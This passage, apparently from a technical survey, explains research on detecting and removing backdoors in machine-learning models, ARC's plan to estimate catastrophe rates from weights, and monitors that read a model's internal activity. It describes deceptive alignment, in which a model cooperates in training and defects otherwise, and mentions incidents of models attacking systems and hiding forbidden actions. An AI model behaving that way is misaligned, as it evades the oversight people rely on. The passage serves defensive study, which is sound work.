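With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, each prediction uses 200,000 answers, and a few thousand predictions are enough for the defender to win at least 98% of the time. A rarer change makes an audit harder but this defence easier, because more of the function's other answers are reliable. For large models, however, ε must be extremely small, because the VC dimension of common neural networks is at least roughly the number of weights. With a trillion weights, ε would have to be far below one in a trillion.

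This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes have an efficient defence.

| Class of functions | Efficient defence |
|---|---|
| Any class with an efficient learning algorithm | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, by examining one run of the tree |
| Circuits of moderate size and small depth | Unknown |
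| All circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

They also prove that some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though their example is artificial.

The defence for decision trees needs no examples. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. The defender counts the questions and raises the alarm if there are too many. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the trigger reaches its leaf after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one, a fraction of at least 2^(−*a*−*b*) of all inputs follow the same two paths and get the wrong answer. This fraction can't exceed ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and at least one of the paths must have 20 or more questions.

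A random input rarely takes a path that long in the original tree. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, so 1,000 such leaves receive less than 0.1% in total. The long path is therefore almost always in the altered tree. A defender who flags every input that reaches 20 questions misses fewer than 0.1% of triggers and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it uses information about how the function reached its answer. Such a defence is hard to extend, for example to formulas. One might look for unusual patterns of signals at each operation, but they give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula whose behaviour is altered on a single input and whose signals show no unusual pattern anywhere. Rewriting the formula before checking the signals would expose the change.

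Backdoors can serve as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The analogy is imperfect because deceptive alignment involves no attacker who has to make the behaviour work for a random trigger. Defences based on learning are also less reassuring against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. But developers have the whole training history, which the defender in the backdoor game lacks.

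### Removing the behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we can choose a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, whatever x and y are. After 101 repetitions with new values of u, the most common result is wrong no more than about 1% of the time. If an attacker has corrupted the program's answer for one particular pair, this method almost never runs the program on that pair.

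The correction works because addition has a known structure that relates the answer for one input to the answers for random other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for data whose true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, where the defender cleans one answer at a time. For a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of a few variables, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender queries the suspect model without reading its code. The cleaned output is essentially the same whether or not someone tampered with the model, and cleaning takes less work than training a new model.

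Their assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the trigger game. The attacker may choose which input to corrupt, but the true labels come from nature and must have the required structure. These assumptions might suit a tax authority that buys a fraud detector and suspects the seller of protecting certain people, provided that fraud depends on the tax return in a simple enough way. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the answers of a general-purpose language model.

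An attacker can also design inputs to fool an honestly trained model. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare a defender that must detect these inputs with one that only has to answer them correctly. They prove that the two kinds of defence are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text, they construct an example in which the defender can answer correctly but, under cryptographic assumptions, can't detect the attack. In this example, answering correctly takes far fewer samples than the original training.

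The difference comes from the number of correct answers. A defender can compare two models and treat any disagreement as a sign of error only when there is one correct answer, because when there are many, two models can disagree and both be right.

The paper's October 2026 revision, written with Anastasiia Struss and retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, emphasises when the defender does its computation. In one constructed task, an attacker can defeat any fixed model of limited size, but a defender that does extra work after seeing the input can still answer correctly. The extra work is roughly the square root of the training computation, so a defender that used 10²⁴ operations in training would need about 10¹² more to respond, ignoring smaller factors.

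Outcome indistinguishability is a property of a fixed predictor, so it doesn't cover this kind of protection. The result is also a limited guide to practice, because the task is artificial and the defender's extra computation doesn't use the trained model, unlike when a language model reasons for longer.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Another approach is to explain the model well enough to predict what it will do on untested inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors, is pursuing a mathematical version of this. The plan, as an ARC researcher describes it in a post, is to watch a network's training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the weights. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate, without first needing to see a catastrophic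 output.

ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The post illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 530 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 53%. An estimator that follows ARC's rule starts from a theoretical reason to expect half and corrects only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 50.000003%. This is a good estimate unless the theory has missed some structure.

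ARC's guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network design, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling when the weights are random. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output better than sampling does, by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer.

Several obstacles stand between this result and the plan:

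- Training gives networks structure that random ones lack, and the estimator needs advice about it. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.
- Someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. This is why ARC wants to monitor training.
- Real inputs, such as users' questions, don't follow a simple formula. ARC would learn their distribution from samples, on the grounds that nobody has optimised nature to look safe, but it has done little work on this.
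- Someone has to define catastrophe as a mathematical function of the model's outputs or their effects. The post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

ARC also hoped to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. That idea is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

Detecting rare catastrophes also requires high accuracy. An estimator that is only as accurate as taking a million samples can't tell a catastrophe rate of one in a billion from zero. The current guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, so it could fail for a particular network that a company has trained.

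Other researchers try to identify the parts of particular networks that produce their behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to give a complete account of these parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

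Lindsey also gives other reasons why some understanding is more urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking". The team now builds monitors that read a model's internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

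### What code access adds

Distinguishers with code access can read the whole predictor. But as with the medical board, a flaw they find in the code counts only as far as it affects average results, so a predictor may pass without anyone, or anything, having understood it.

The check on decision trees shows how much information is lost by averaging over inputs. Suppose the original tree is the reference and the altered tree is the predictor. A distinguisher could count the questions on the path to decide whether to trust the predictor's answer. The two trees give different answers on at most one input in a trillion, so the distinguisher's advantage would be at most one in a trillion, and the altered tree would pass any realistic audit. The same check catches a random trigger more than 99.9% of the time when it is used to monitor each input on arrival.

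An auditor learns a little about a program when a distinguisher succeeds. In the survival example, A_diabetic showed that the program overestimated survival for patients with diabetes. But if every distinguisher fails, the auditor learns only that no test in the class works, and the program may be as hard to understand as before. The audit-and-update procedure can even make a predictor harder to understand, because it may add thousands of corrections.

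ARC's approach would support a different safety argument. A reliable estimate of the harm rate from the model's weights would bound that rate directly, without comparing the model to a safe reference, and would account for harmful inputs too rare to appear in any sample. But someone would have to write down what counts as harm, which the indistinguishability criterion doesn't require.

Monitoring a model may not require a full explanation of it. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the mechanism by which a deceptive model infers that it is in training. That mechanism should behave differently on a trigger than on most ordinary inputs, so a defender could watch for the change without understanding the rest of the network. They acknowledge that there are few examples of such defences.
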